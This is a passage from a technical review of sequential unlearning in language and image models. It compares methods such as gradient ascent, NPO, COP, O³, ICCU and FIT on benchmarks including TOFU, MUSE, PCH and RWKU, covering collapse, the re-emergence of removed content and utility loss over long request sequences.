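Under gradient ascent, the model could answer almost nothing about plants by the end and scored zero on a general test, so it is unlikely to have recovered its knowledge of animals. Re-emergence also cannot explain its forget quality of only 0.060 on task D, which was measured immediately after the model was trained to forget that content. Li and colleagues also print replies from a model unlearned with gradient difference. After one task it gave a coherent refusal, and after three more rounds it produced repetitive nonsense.

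The fall from 0.38 to 0.01 reflects over-unlearning to the point of collapse, and the paper reports no sign that the removed content came back. The published scores don't separate zeros for correct answers from zeros for gibberish, so a few of the zeros may be correct answers. Much of the damage was done by the end of the first task, when the model scored 0.120 on retained questions that, by construction, it had answered correctly before unlearning.

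Under refusal training, forget quality on task A instead rose with every later task, because the model had begun to refuse questions of all kinds, including those about retained entities. This rise and the earlier fall both came from growing damage to the model, though of different kinds.

Li and colleagues' own method, LUMoE, held forget quality on task A at 1.00 throughout. It trains a small add-on module for each task and leaves the original model unchanged. A separate model identifies the subject of each question and switches on the module that refuses it. This design prevents later tasks from disturbing earlier ones, but it only controls access to the content, which remains in the original parameters. A question whose subject goes unrecognized reaches the original model.

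### Forgotten content that may have moved

Wu and colleagues designed their network, TFR-Net, to prevent removed content from re-emerging. It turns individual *channels*, the separate outputs of a layer, up or down without changing the parameters of the underlying model, LLaMA-7B. For each request, it estimates which channels matter for the forget data but not for the retain data, keeps a running record of these estimates, and suppresses channels that repeatedly score high. It then partly restores suppressed channels that seem useful for retained tasks and have little connection with past or current requests. If the update harms performance on the retain data too much, TFR-Net cancels all of it.

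The tests ran for 20 requests of eight examples each, drawn from one of three question sets. The table compares the method's final accuracy on the forget task with that of attention smoothing, the strongest competing method overall.

| Forget task | TFR-Net, final accuracy | Attention smoothing, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0% | 36% |
| OpenBookQA | 27% | 35% |
| BoolQ | 55% | 65% |

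TFR-Net came close to chance on both OpenBookQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and BoolQ, where guessing yes or no would give 50%. Its average score for balancing forgetting with retained accuracy was 59.4, compared with 51.0 for attention smoothing. It had much less effect on TOFU, where privacy leakage fell only from 28.1 in the original model to 27.3, so an attacker could still detect the forget set almost as easily as before.

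The direct evidence for re-emergence is weaker than the paper's framing suggests. Wu and colleagues show that few of the channels initially ranked most relevant to the forget data remain near the top after 20 requests. But they rank the channels on the current request each time, and request 16 contains different examples from request 1, which may depend on different channels. To show that the content of request 1 had moved, they would have to rank the channels for request 1 again after request 16.

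Their accuracy figures don't settle whether content removed early stays removed, because they cover the whole forget task at requests 5, 10, 15 and 20, with no separate figure for each past request. In the most relevant comparison, final accuracy on the forget task was higher without the check on channels' past links to forget data, by 4 points on Arithmetic, 2 on OpenBookQA and 4 on BoolQ. Re-emergence of removed content would also raise accuracy, but with 100 test questions per task, these differences amount to two to four answers and are small enough to be chance.

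### Images that came back

The best evidence comes from image generators. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 300 portraits, one request at a time, from a model trained on the CelebA-HQ collection. They measured how closely the model could reproduce each portrait right after its deletion and again after the final request. They counted a portrait as forgotten if its similarity score was below 0.7. The *reappearance rate* is the share of portraits forgotten right after deletion that scored 0.7 or above under the final model.

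| Method | Reappeared after 50 requests | Reappeared after 300 | Image quality after 300 (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 53.9% | 135.0 |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 49.8% | 28.3 |
| Forward KL | 0.7% | 19.1% | 33.4 |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 52.3% | 21.9 |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.1 |

EraseDiff had badly damaged the model, but ReTrack and Prompt-Free had not, so collapse cannot explain the results of the latter two. Prompt-Free's percentages imply that all 300 portraits passed the immediate check, but half of its deletions failed later. Testing only the latest request would have missed those failures and given Prompt-Free a perfect score.

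The exact rates depend heavily on which portraits are in the sequence. With three different sets of 200, EraseDiff's rate was 37%, 7% and 41%, and SISS's ranged from 5.5% to 20.5%. The rates also combine old and new requests. The first portrait had been through 299 later updates and the last through none, so the rate for the earliest requests may be higher than the overall rate.

Kim and colleagues tried to predict, at the time of deletion, which portraits would reappear. They searched slightly altered versions of each deleted portrait for one that the model could still restore easily from noise. Portraits with such a version were more likely to reappear within the next 30 requests. This predictor was useful but far from reliable, with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.75 for the four methods tested, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Their own method, LASTING, aims each deletion at the most easily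 restored version instead of the original portrait.

Lin and colleagues also tracked each removed class through the last request in their CLIP experiments. Their method computes a task vector for every request, combines all the vectors so far, and applies the result to the original model. Accuracy on the first class was 64% before unlearning. With plain averaging of the vectors, it fell to 0% after the class was removed, then rose to 4% after the fourth request and 16% after the fifth. When they dropped the components that pointed in conflicting directions, accuracy on that class stayed at 0%.

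Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that conflicts cause re-emergence, but dilution could also cause it. In an ordinary average of five vectors, the first has a fifth of the weight it had alone. Over the same five requests, accuracy on retained classes rose from 55.8% to 57.8%, toward the original 59.4%, which is consistent with the model drifting back to its starting point. With gradient ascent applied in the usual sequential way, accuracy on the first class never rose above 2%, but accuracy on retained classes fell to 44%.

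### Thin evidence for language models

Language-model studies that score past requests separately have mostly found that early removals hold. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a model that had unlearned four topics in turn could answer none of the questions on the first three but still answered 12% of those on the fourth, so the 3% average came entirely from the newest request. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) removed material from a language model in three steps and reports that its method kept the earlier sets forgotten. In one of its tests, the sets were sentences from Harry Potter grouped by character. Both results come from papers that proposed the method they tested.

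None of these studies shows content removed by an early request returning in a language model that otherwise still works well. This is weak evidence that the content stays removed, because the sequences tested for this had only three or four requests. ReTrack would also have looked safe on a short test, since about 2% of its deleted portraits had reappeared after 50 requests, but about half had reappeared after 300.

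## What happens over tens or hundreds of requests?

Most experiments on sequential unlearning stop after three to five requests. *MUSE* tests four, as do Li and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues test five. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) tests ten requests on questions about real people, but only three on TOFU and four on science topics. Ren and colleagues expect users of a deployed model to send far more than 20 requests. The few longer tests show that some methods look stable over the first requests but fail later.

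### Why five requests are too few

Suppose two methods each reduce a model's remaining utility by 3% per request. One continues at that rate, while the other breaks the model at the ninth request. After five requests, both models keep 86% of their utility, so their scores are identical. A short run can measure the rate of decline but can't show whether that rate will last. There is some reason to doubt it will, since losses that grow with the square of parameter drift look small and steady at the start.

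Even two more requests can change the result of a comparison. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* compared two strengths of the same regularizer over four requests on MUSE's news articles. After two requests, the weaker setting scored slightly better on retained knowledge, at 0.415 against 0.405. Its score fell to 0.103 after the third request and 0.061 after the fourth, while the stronger setting ended at 0.410.

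### Ten books, one at a time

In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten books from Project Gutenberg, then had the model unlearn them in ten successive requests. To test forgetting, they gave the model 100 tokens of a book and used ROUGE to compare its continuation with the book's next 100 tokens. They measured utility with MMLU and MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation on a scale up to 10.

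The paper's own method, Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), is a variant of task vectors. It trains the model further on the book, partly with randomly mismatched continuations, and changes only the parameters that the book affects most. It then subtracts the change. Each cell in the table gives the MMLU score in percent, followed by the MT-Bench score. The original model scored 66.2% on MMLU and 8.2 on MT-Bench.

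| Method | Book 1 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Book 8 | Book 9 | Book 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.2 / 8.2 | 48.5 / 8.0 | 31.0 / 7.6 | 26.7 / 7.7 | 20.0 / 7.4 | 20.0 / 7.4 |
| Gradient difference | 65.4 / 8.0 | 65.8 / 8.0 | 64.0 / 4.9 | 61.1 / 4.4 | 63.1 / 4.3 | 60.8 / 4.5 |
| Task vectors | 66.2 / 8.2 | 49.8 / 8.1 | 48.9 / 8.2 | 35.2 / 7.9 | 0.0 / 4.2 | 0.0 / 3.9 |
| NPO | 66.0 / 8.2 | 65.4 / 8.1 | 62.0 / 8.0 | 57.8 / 8.1 | 54.9 / 8.0 | 54.8 / 8.0 |
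| SSU | 66.3 / 8.2 | 64.3 / 8.3 | 64.3 / 8.1 | 62.6 / 8.2 | 60.5 / 8.1 | 60.2 / 8.0 |

Gradient difference appeared to do almost no harm for four books, but at the fifth the model lost more than a third of its MT-Bench score, while its MMLU score barely moved. With task vectors, the model still conversed nearly as well as the original after eight books. After the ninth, it scored zero on MMLU, and its continuations shared almost no words with any book. Its MMLU score had already been falling, which gave some warning of this failure, but its MT-Bench score gave none. Tests with many sequential requests therefore need more than one measure of utility.

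The methods failed sooner on Mistral-7B, from which Dou and colleagues removed six books. Gradient ascent scored zero on both MMLU and MT-Bench at the fourth book. Task vectors fell from 55.8% to zero on MMLU at the fifth, and gradient difference fell from 7.2 to 2.8 on MT-Bench.

The researchers also cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through, after the fifth book on Llama and the third on Mistral. Both task-vector collapses came after that cut, and the gradual declines on Llama got steeper. NPO lost 4.2 points of MMLU over the first five books and 7.2 over the next five, while SSU lost 1.9 and then 4.0. Extending the trend from the first five books would have underestimated the damage for both methods. But the books differ in length and the study used only one order, so the later books may have been more damaging to remove.

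The evidence on forgetting is weaker, because the original model reproduced little of the books. Its ROUGE score (counting single words) was 0.272 on the first book and 0.235 on books outside the fine-tuning set. SSU lowered the score on the tenth book from 0.267 to 0.248.

Dou and colleagues also tracked each book after its removal and found that scores sometimes rose again under every unlearning method they tested. With NPO on Llama, the average for previously removed books was 0.253 after the ninth request, compared with 0.266 for the original model. After the tenth, both models scored 0.260. The NPO model could still hold a conversation, so this may be re-emergence in a working language model, which the shorter tests had not found. But a difference of 0.01 on 200 sampled passages could also be chance.

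### Three hundred short documents

Xu and colleagues ran sequences of up to 300 requests with their method FIT on five models, from Yi-6B to Qwen3-14B. For these tests they built a benchmark called PCH, named for its personal, copyrighted and harmful content. GPT-4o wrote 200 items of each kind. The personal items are profiles of invented people, and the copyrighted ones are invented research papers and pieces of code. The harmful items are texts such as rumors and conspiracy theories, without usable instructions for causing harm. Each item has one question with an answer copied from the text, such as the street where an invented man lives.

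The researchers fine-tuned each model on all 600 items, then removed a random 300, one item per request. They scored the model after every 60 requests, on everything removed so far and everything still retained. The score for a set $S$ combines three measures of the model's answers:

$$g(S) = \left(\mathrm{Prob}_S \cdot \mathrm{ROUGE}_S \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_S\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Prob}$ is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. With $g^*$ for the retrained model's score, the two metrics are

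$$\text{Forget Degree} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\left|\frac{g(F)}{g^*(F)}-1\right|\right),$$

$$\text{Retain Utility} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\left|\frac{g(R)}{g^*(R)}-1\right|\right).$$

Forget Degree and Retain Utility both equal 1 when the unlearned model matches the retrained one. If the retrained model scores 0.4 on the forget set, an unlearned model gets a Forget Degree of 0.75 whether it scores 0.3 or 0.5, and zero if it scores either 0 or at least 0.8. Forget Degree therefore penalizes over-unlearning, but a zero could mean either that the model has collapsed or that it has unlearned nothing. Retain Utility distinguishes these cases, since only the collapsed model would score near zero on it too.

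Xu and colleagues estimated the reference results at intermediate checkpoints by interpolating linearly between the fine-tuned model's results and a retrained model's, rather than training a separate reference model for each checkpoint. The same estimates apply to every method, so comparisons between methods at one checkpoint are more reliable than small changes in one method's score across checkpoints.

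On Llama-3-8B, a single run of gradient ascent had little effect, but in a sequence of 100 requests, accuracy on both forget and retain data fell rapidly within about the first 25. Twenty-five PCH items are fewer than the 40 pairs in TOFU's smallest forget set, so little data was needed to damage the model. The number of updates may matter more than the amount of data. TOFU's standard run on 400 pairs takes about 63 updates, whereas unlearning 300 documents separately takes at least 300. The experiments also use a version of Adam, which rescales its steps, so one document can move the model about as far as a batch of 32.

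The next table shows Forget Degree on Llama-3-8B as requests accumulate, followed by three measures of utility after request 300. GSM8K is a set of math word problems. O³, the method proposed in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, trains small add-on modules and uses a detector to determine when to apply them.

| Method | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | Retain Utility | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
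| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with KL | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
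| O³ | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | – | – |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

The ranking depends on how many requests the test includes. O³ scored slightly higher than FIT after 60 requests, and both O³ and ALKN scored higher than FIT after 120. Their scores kept falling while FIT's leveled off, so FIT led from request 180 onward. Each score is an average of five runs with a spread of roughly 0.05, so FIT's lead at 180 is within the noise, but its lead at 300 is less likely to be noise.

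After 60 requests, the model looked as ruined under gradient difference as under plain gradient ascent, but by the end it had recovered about half of its Retain Utility. Training on retained items at every request may have slowly repaired it. Stopping the test at 60 requests would have made gradient difference look worse, and O³ look better, than they did by the end.

The point of collapse also depends on the model, so 25 requests is not a general limit, even for gradient ascent. On Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent still had a Forget Degree of 0.62 after 60 requests and 0.27 after 120, and reached zero by 180. On Llama-2-7B, NPO with a KL regularizer scored between 0.82 and 0.89 at every checkpoint, with no downward trend.

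MMLU scores again failed to reflect some of the worst damage. After 300 requests, Qwen3-14B unlearned with gradient ascent and a KL regularizer still scored 68.1% on MMLU, compared with 80.0% for the retrained model. But it solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the retrained model solved 84.8%. Guessing helps on MMLU but barely helps on GSM8K, where the model must carry out several steps correctly. With FIT, Qwen3-14B lost 0.8 points on MMLU and 10.6 on GSM8K.

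### How FIT works, and which parts matter

FIT processes each request in three steps. It first divides the document into chunks and compares each one with the text of earlier requests. If a chunk resembles earlier text, FIT measures how much the model's loss on the request changes without it:

$$\Delta L = \left|L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}\right|.$$

FIT skips the chunk only if this difference is small. The check is meant to keep a new name or address in the request even when the sentence around it is familiar.

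FIT then chooses an unlearning method for each request based on how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the numerical representation of the input text. If the response is weak, FIT uses random labeling, an aggressive method that trains the model on wrong answers. If it is moderate, FIT uses NPO. If it is strong, FIT adds a KL regularizer to NPO, since these requests carry the greatest risk of damage.

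The last step selects which layers to change. FIT switches off each layer in turn, records how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of layers with the largest effect.

Xu and colleagues removed these steps one at a time on Llama-3-8B. Each pair of scores below gives Forget Degree and then Retain Utility.

| Version | After 60 requests | After 300 requests | GSM8K after 300 |
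|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 57.0 |
| Without the filter | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 55.7 |
| Without layer selection | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 55.0 |
| Without the choice of method | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.07 | 14.1 |

The choice of method appeared to be the least important of FIT's three steps after 60 requests, but it was clearly the most important by request 300. Someone who had tested FIT on a shorter sequence might have dropped this step, which later kept the model working.

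The benefit may come mainly from avoiding aggressive methods on sensitive requests rather than from switching methods. NPO with a KL regularizer, applied to every request without any of FIT's steps, scored 0.59 and 0.60 after 300 requests, far better than FIT did when it didn't choose a method for each request.

These results come from the paper that introduced both FIT and PCH, and PCH may suit FIT's filter particularly well. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark items from fixed prompts, and the text the filter discards is full of stock words such as "hypothetical" and "pattern". Xu and colleagues also report that FIT did better than ALKN and O³ on TOFU and MUSE, which partly addresses this concern.

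### Other effects of a long sequence

Unlearning can also become gradually less effective while the model keeps its utility. Shi and colleagues tested five methods on image classifiers over dozens of requests, each covering either a random 1% of the training images or one whole class. On Tiny-ImageNet, utility mostly stayed stable. But when the requests covered random images, accuracy on the data in the last request was on average about 33% higher than when the same method handled a single request. The parameter updates also became smaller as the sequence went on.

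In the tests on whole classes, one method, SalUn, forgot each class well at first, but the model later recognized most of the classes from about request 35 to request 60 again. A five-request test could not have detected this. Results were less uniform on CIFAR-100, a second image collection, where some methods damaged the model and others hardly forgot anything even in a single run.

Leaving the parameters unchanged avoids these problems but creates another that depends on the number of requests. CURaTE stores a numerical representation of each item to be forgotten and refuses any question similar enough to a stored item. Bae and colleagues report that it preserves other knowledge almost perfectly, but each stored item adds another chance of refusing a harmless question by mistake. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, 300 stored items would block about 26% of harmless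 questions. The actual rate depends on how well the system separates similar questions, and ten requests are too few to show how it grows.

### A request is not a fixed amount

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that takes both images and text, on 100 invented people, then removed 50 of them, either all at once or in five requests of ten. Removing all 50 at once lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%. After five requests, that score and accuracy on the other 50 people were almost completely gone. The pattern held for all three methods tested (gradient ascent with and without a KL regularizer, and NPO).

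The contrast is smaller for knowledge about the retained people. A single run of gradient ascent had already cut accuracy on questions with a photograph from 70.0% to 14.8%. Kawakami and colleagues also removed knowledge of 20 real celebrities that the model had learned in its original training, and that single run cut its MMBench score by over 90%. Tests that sequentially remove recently fine-tuned facts may therefore understate the damage from removing older knowledge.

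The number of requests is a poor measure of how much content a model must forget. PULSE's five requests cover 500 questions in total, while PCH's 300 requests cover 300 short documents.

| Study | Requests | Content of each | Total | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MUSE* | 4 | About 0.8 million tokens | 3.3 million tokens | Same news source |
| Lu and colleagues | 5 | 80 question-and-answer pairs | 400 pairs | One template |
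| Kawakami and colleagues | 5 | 10 people, 100 questions | 500 questions | One template |
| Dou and colleagues | 10 | One book | Ten books | Mostly unrelated books |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 | One short document | 300 documents | Three kinds of text, with repeated phrasing |

Most PCH documents have fewer than 100 tokens, though many exceed 200. Even if they averaged 500, all 300 together would contain 150,000 tokens, less than a fifth of one MUSE request. *Pride and Prejudice*, one of the ten books that Dou and colleagues removed, is roughly 150,000 tokens long. Their settings use two 200-token passages per update, so a book of that length takes about 400 updates.

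Similar requests can make a long sequence more damaging, but methods can also collapse when the requests are varied. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* argues that real requests are often alike, which would make cascading degradation more likely. PCH has a lot of repeated wording, and the filter improved its results. But gradient difference and task vectors also collapsed in the book study, where the subjects ranged from astronomy to Alice in Wonderland.

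No two of these studies can be compared to isolate the effect of the number of requests, because their models, methods, data and amount of training all differ. PCH would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could remove the same 300 documents in 1, 5, 30 and 300 runs, keeping the total number of updates the same where batch sizes allow it. The results would help developers who can collect requests into periodic rounds, as *ICCU* assumes, decide how many runs to do.

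## Which methods hold up, and do papers agree?

A developer handling a series of deletion requests can keep new updates from disturbing earlier ones, put the deletions in a separate add-on, have the model refuse questions about deleted content, or start again from the original model for each request. Researchers have tried all four approaches on TOFU, and their results differ widely. One method, ALKN, preserved most of a model's utility in one paper and almost none in another.

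### Blocking the directions that earlier requests used

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) proposes COP, a method that restricts each update so that it does not affect earlier deletions. COP works separately on each linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. An update $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output for $x$ by $\Delta W x$. If that product is zero for every input that an earlier forget set produces at that layer, the layer's outputs for that forget set stay the same.

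After each request, COP runs the forget set through the model, records the inputs to each layer and compresses them into a limited number of perpendicular unit vectors. These form the columns of a matrix $V$, and the developer can then delete the data. For later requests, COP replaces the gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G(I-P), \qquad P = VV^\top.$$

For any $x$ within the stored directions, $Px = x$, so $\tilde G x = 0$ and the update has no effect on it.

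This guards against both re-emergence and further over-unlearning, because the response to a protected input cannot change. COP also applies the rule to the retain term's gradient, which prevents retain training from restoring removed content along the protected directions, but also from repairing utility along them.

Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on an old example never changes if all of the example's layer inputs lie within the stored directions. Their runs only approximate these conditions because compression discards some directions, the AdamW optimizer rescales each step after the projection, and some parameters receive no projection. The guarantee also doesn't cover paraphrases of the forgotten text.

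The protection uses up capacity. Each request can add up to $r_{\max}$ directions per layer and none are ever released, so after $k$ requests the number of blocked directions $r$ satisfies

$$r \le \min(d,\; k\,r_{\max}),$$

where $d$ is the length of the layer's input. Only the other $d-r$ directions remain available for training. Most layers of Llama-3.2-1B have $d = 2{,}048$, and the main experiments set $r_{\max}$ to 256. If every request used its full quota, eight requests would leave those layers with nothing to train. A quota of 16 would last for 128 requests, but in tests with quotas of 16, 64 and 256, final utility rose with the quota. The setting that protected utility best is also the one that could run out soonest.

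Under COP, overlap between requests could also prevent later removals. If a new forget set produces layer inputs that already lie within the stored directions, the projected gradient is zero and the layer cannot help forget that set. In cascading degradation, by contrast, overlap makes later removals too strong.

### COP on invented authors and real people

For the TOFU test, Belieni and colleagues split the 5% forget set into five requests of two authors each. They also used RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real, well-known people whom models learn about in their original training. They removed 20 of these people in five requests of four and used questions about the other 180 as the retain set. Every gradient method had a retain term, so "GA" in these results is what TOFU calls gradient difference. The table gives utility after the fifth request, without and with COP.

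| Method | TOFU, 1B model | TOFU, 3B model | RWKU, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.497 |
| GA | 0.159 / 0.461 | 0.224 / 0.566 | 0.366 / 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.496 / 0.532 | 0.456 / 0.571 | 0.603 / 0.605 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 / 0.517 | 0.554 / 0.600 | 0.620 / 0.720 |
| Refusal training | 0.037 / 0.465 | 0.056 / 0.477 | 0.559 / 0.569 |
| O³ | 0.576 | 0.639 | 0.062 |
| ALKN | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.156 |

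COP raised final utility in every pair, but some pairs are better evidence than others. COP protects nothing during the first request, so a method run with the same settings should score the same with and without it at that point. On the 1B model, this was true of GA (0.524 and 0.526) and SimNPO. NPO's two versions already differed in how much they had forgotten, because Belieni and colleagues chose the settings for each version separately. NPO's gain of 0.036 therefore reflects both COP and the different settings. GA's gain of 0.302 does not have this problem, and it is too large to be a side effect of slightly weaker forgetting.

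GA forgot less with COP. Its final ROUGE score on all five forget sets was 0.34, compared with 0.17 without COP. But the model without COP had lost most of its utility, and 0.34 is closer to what a retrained model usually scores on TOFU.

O³ had the highest final utility on TOFU, but whether it forgot anything depends on the measure. Its forget-set ROUGE on the 1B model was 0.30, the same as NPO with COP. Its *exact memorization* was still 0.84, down from 0.97 in the original model, while NPO with COP scored 0.56. Exact memorization measures how often the model's top prediction for the next token is right when it is given the correct answer up to that point. ROUGE scores only what the model writes unaided. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal can therefore have a low forget-set ROUGE and still continue the true answer once given its first few words.

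On RWKU, O³ had the opposite problem. It gave few correct answers about the removed people, but its utility fell from the original model's 0.497 to 0.273 after the first request and 0.062 after the fifth. Several other methods finished above 0.497, but this isn't a general improvement, because the utility test includes questions about the 180 people whom the retain term trains on. O³ uses no retain data, so it cannot gain from this, but that doesn't explain why its utility fell.

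Belieni and colleagues list their study's main limits: one random seed, five requests, models of at most 3 billion parameters, forgetting measured only on the questions used for unlearning, and no attempt to recover the removed content. The retain set was also easier than a real one because it excluded the data in all five requests from the start, so retain training could never reinforce an author whom a later request would remove.

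### An adapter with a switch

O³, the method proposed in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, freezes the original model and trains an *adapter*, a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ beside each weight matrix. The adapted layer computes

$$h = Wx + w\,ABx,$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the user's question. The adapter learns to give refusals or random answers on the forget data. All requests share one adapter, and a penalty pushes each new version of $A$ to be perpendicular to the last, so that requests interfere less.

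A separate detector sets $w$. For each request, O³ trains a small text model on the forget data and learns how far typical forget questions lie from the center of that data. It compares every new question with all past requests and uses the highest resulting weight. An unrelated question gets a weight near zero, so the model that answers it is almost the original. O³ can therefore protect utility without retain data, but a forget question that the detector misses also reaches the original model, which still contains the removed content.

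O³'s own paper reports excellent results on TOFU. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the forget data fell from 85.3% to 15.5% over three deletion requests, while accuracy on retained authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. The requests were TOFU's overlapping 1%, 5% and 10% sets, so O³ removed the two authors in the smallest set three times, which left little chance for knowledge of them to return.

The detector's accuracy suggests a reason for the failure on RWKU. For the 10% set, its AUC was 0.99 for separating forget questions from general facts, but 0.93 for separating them from questions about other invented authors. RWKU's retained questions are about other famous people and look much like the forget questions. A detector that cannot tell them apart will switch on the adapter for questions about nearly everyone.

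### Rules in place of training

The method in *ICCU* uses refusal rules instead of training the model. It sorts each forget set into clusters of similar questions, and a language model writes one rule for each cluster. The developer keeps the rules and the clusters' average positions, and can delete the data. When a user asks a question, ICCU checks whether it is close to any cluster. If so, a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies.

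Adding a rule does not change the existing ones, so the order of requests does not affect the final set of rules, and the developer can reverse a deletion by removing its rules. With Llama-3-8B and the same three overlapping TOFU sets, ICCU refused 92.5% of questions about the 20 authors in the 10% set and 0.6% of questions about the other authors. It refused 7.5% of questions in the 1% task's retain set, but about 9% of the questions in that set concern authors in the two larger forget sets, so most of these refusals were probably correct.

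ICCU also includes a longer test of 20 separate requests, each covering five authors. Refusal rates for earlier requests changed by no more than about 0.02 as new rules were added. Wrong refusals on the other 100 authors rose from about 2% to 5%. Some increase likely follows from the design, because the distance at which a question triggers the second check can grow with new requests but never shrinks.

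ICCU's rules, like LUMoE's modules, only control access to content that remains in the model, so anyone who obtains the parameters can bypass them. A refusal also reveals that somebody asked for a removal, and the rules are a readable record of the topics people wanted deleted.

### Starting again from the original model

Returning to the original model at each request and unlearning the whole accumulated set avoids most of these problems. Each run removes the early content again, so later updates cannot bring it back, and no damage carries over. In the comparisons by Wuerkaixi and colleagues on TOFU, this preserved more utility than unlearning in sequence. With $T$ requests of $n$ items each, however, the developer has to process

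$$n(1+2+\cdots+T) = \frac{nT(T+1)}{2}$$

items instead of $nT$. That is 10.5 times as many for 20 requests and about 150 times as many for 300. Collecting requests into fewer rounds lowers the cost but makes people wait longer.

Keeping the original model and all the deleted data, as this approach requires, may be harder to accept than the computing cost.

SISA needs neither. It trains a separate model on each shard and combines their answers, so with 20 shards, one deletion means repeating about a twentieth of the training. But a batch of 40 records scattered at random would affect about 17 of the 20 shards on average, so batching saves less retraining than it seems unless related records share a shard. The developer must also choose this design before training, keep all the remaining data, and accept that each model learns from only part of it.

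| Approach | Original parameters | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| COP | Change with each request | Stored directions for each layer, retain data |
| O³ | Stay the same | An adapter, a detector for each request, scores for the forget data |
| ICCU | Stay the same | Refusal rules and cluster positions |
| Restarting | Change from a fresh copy each time | The original model and all deleted data |
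| SISA | Retrained for affected shards only | All remaining data and a model for each shard |

Full retraining is sometimes fast enough to make these choices unnecessary. When the unwanted data entered the model only through fine-tuning, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning without it. Lu and colleagues did this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B in about 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with just over two minutes for NPO and eight for their own method, DareU. At that rate, five exact removals would take under two hours, which many organizations could manage. Approximate methods matter more when the data was part of the original training.

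Unlike the other methods, DareU takes its training signal from a small classifier, which Lu and colleagues train to recognize whose data a response resembles. They then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that the classifier does not trace to the people who want their data removed, while a regularizer keeps the model's behavior on retain data close to the original. A plausible wrong answer can receive a full reward, so training puts less pressure on the model to produce gibberish. After a single run on 400 pairs, about 4% of DareU's answers to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 24% for NPO.

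Lu and colleagues report that over five rounds of 80 pairs, DareU's forget-set ROUGE stayed close to the retrained model's and its retain-set ROUGE remained decent, but they show the scores only as a graph. In the single run, retain-set ROUGE was 0.797, compared with 0.917 for the retrained model, so even scores that held steady over five rounds would start from a noticeable loss. That loss hardly depended on forget-set size, with retain-set scores of 0.803, 0.797 and 0.811 after removing 200, 400 and 800 pairs.

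The result is encouraging for a method that changes the model's parameters, but it covers only five rounds, and none of the seven unlearning methods that Lu and colleagues compared it with was designed for sequential requests. DareU also has a drawback when requests are repeated. Its classifier was trained on the data that people want deleted, and the developer must either keep that classifier for the next request or train a new one.

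### The same methods in different papers

ALKN, which reduces training on partly forgotten text and limits which parameters can change, has the most contradictory results. The next table compares it with O³ and with NPO, which is combined with a regularizer in each test. The table shows the share of original utility left at the end for the two TOFU tests, and the Retain Utility score for Xu and colleagues, where 100% matches the retrained model.

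| Test | NPO | ALKN | O³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues: Phi-1.5, five requests of 80 pairs | 35% | 87% | – |
| Belieni and colleagues: Llama-3.2-1B, five requests of 40 pairs | 83% | 1% | 96% |
| Xu and colleagues: Llama-3-8B, 300 short documents | 60% | 62% | 63% |

ALKN does much better than NPO in the first test, much worse in the second and about as well in the third. The requests in the second test were half as large as in the first, so request size cannot explain ALKN's collapse there. ALKN kept working through 300 requests on one Llama model, so it is not simply unsuited to Llama models, although a smaller Llama might be more fragile.

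The settings are a more likely cause. In the test by Belieni and colleagues, ALKN lost 0.065 of utility at the first request, about six times its loss in the ALKN paper, even though the request removed half as many authors. The training was evidently much stronger from the start. Belieni and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rate, number of steps and learning-rate decay, and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of final utility and forget quality.

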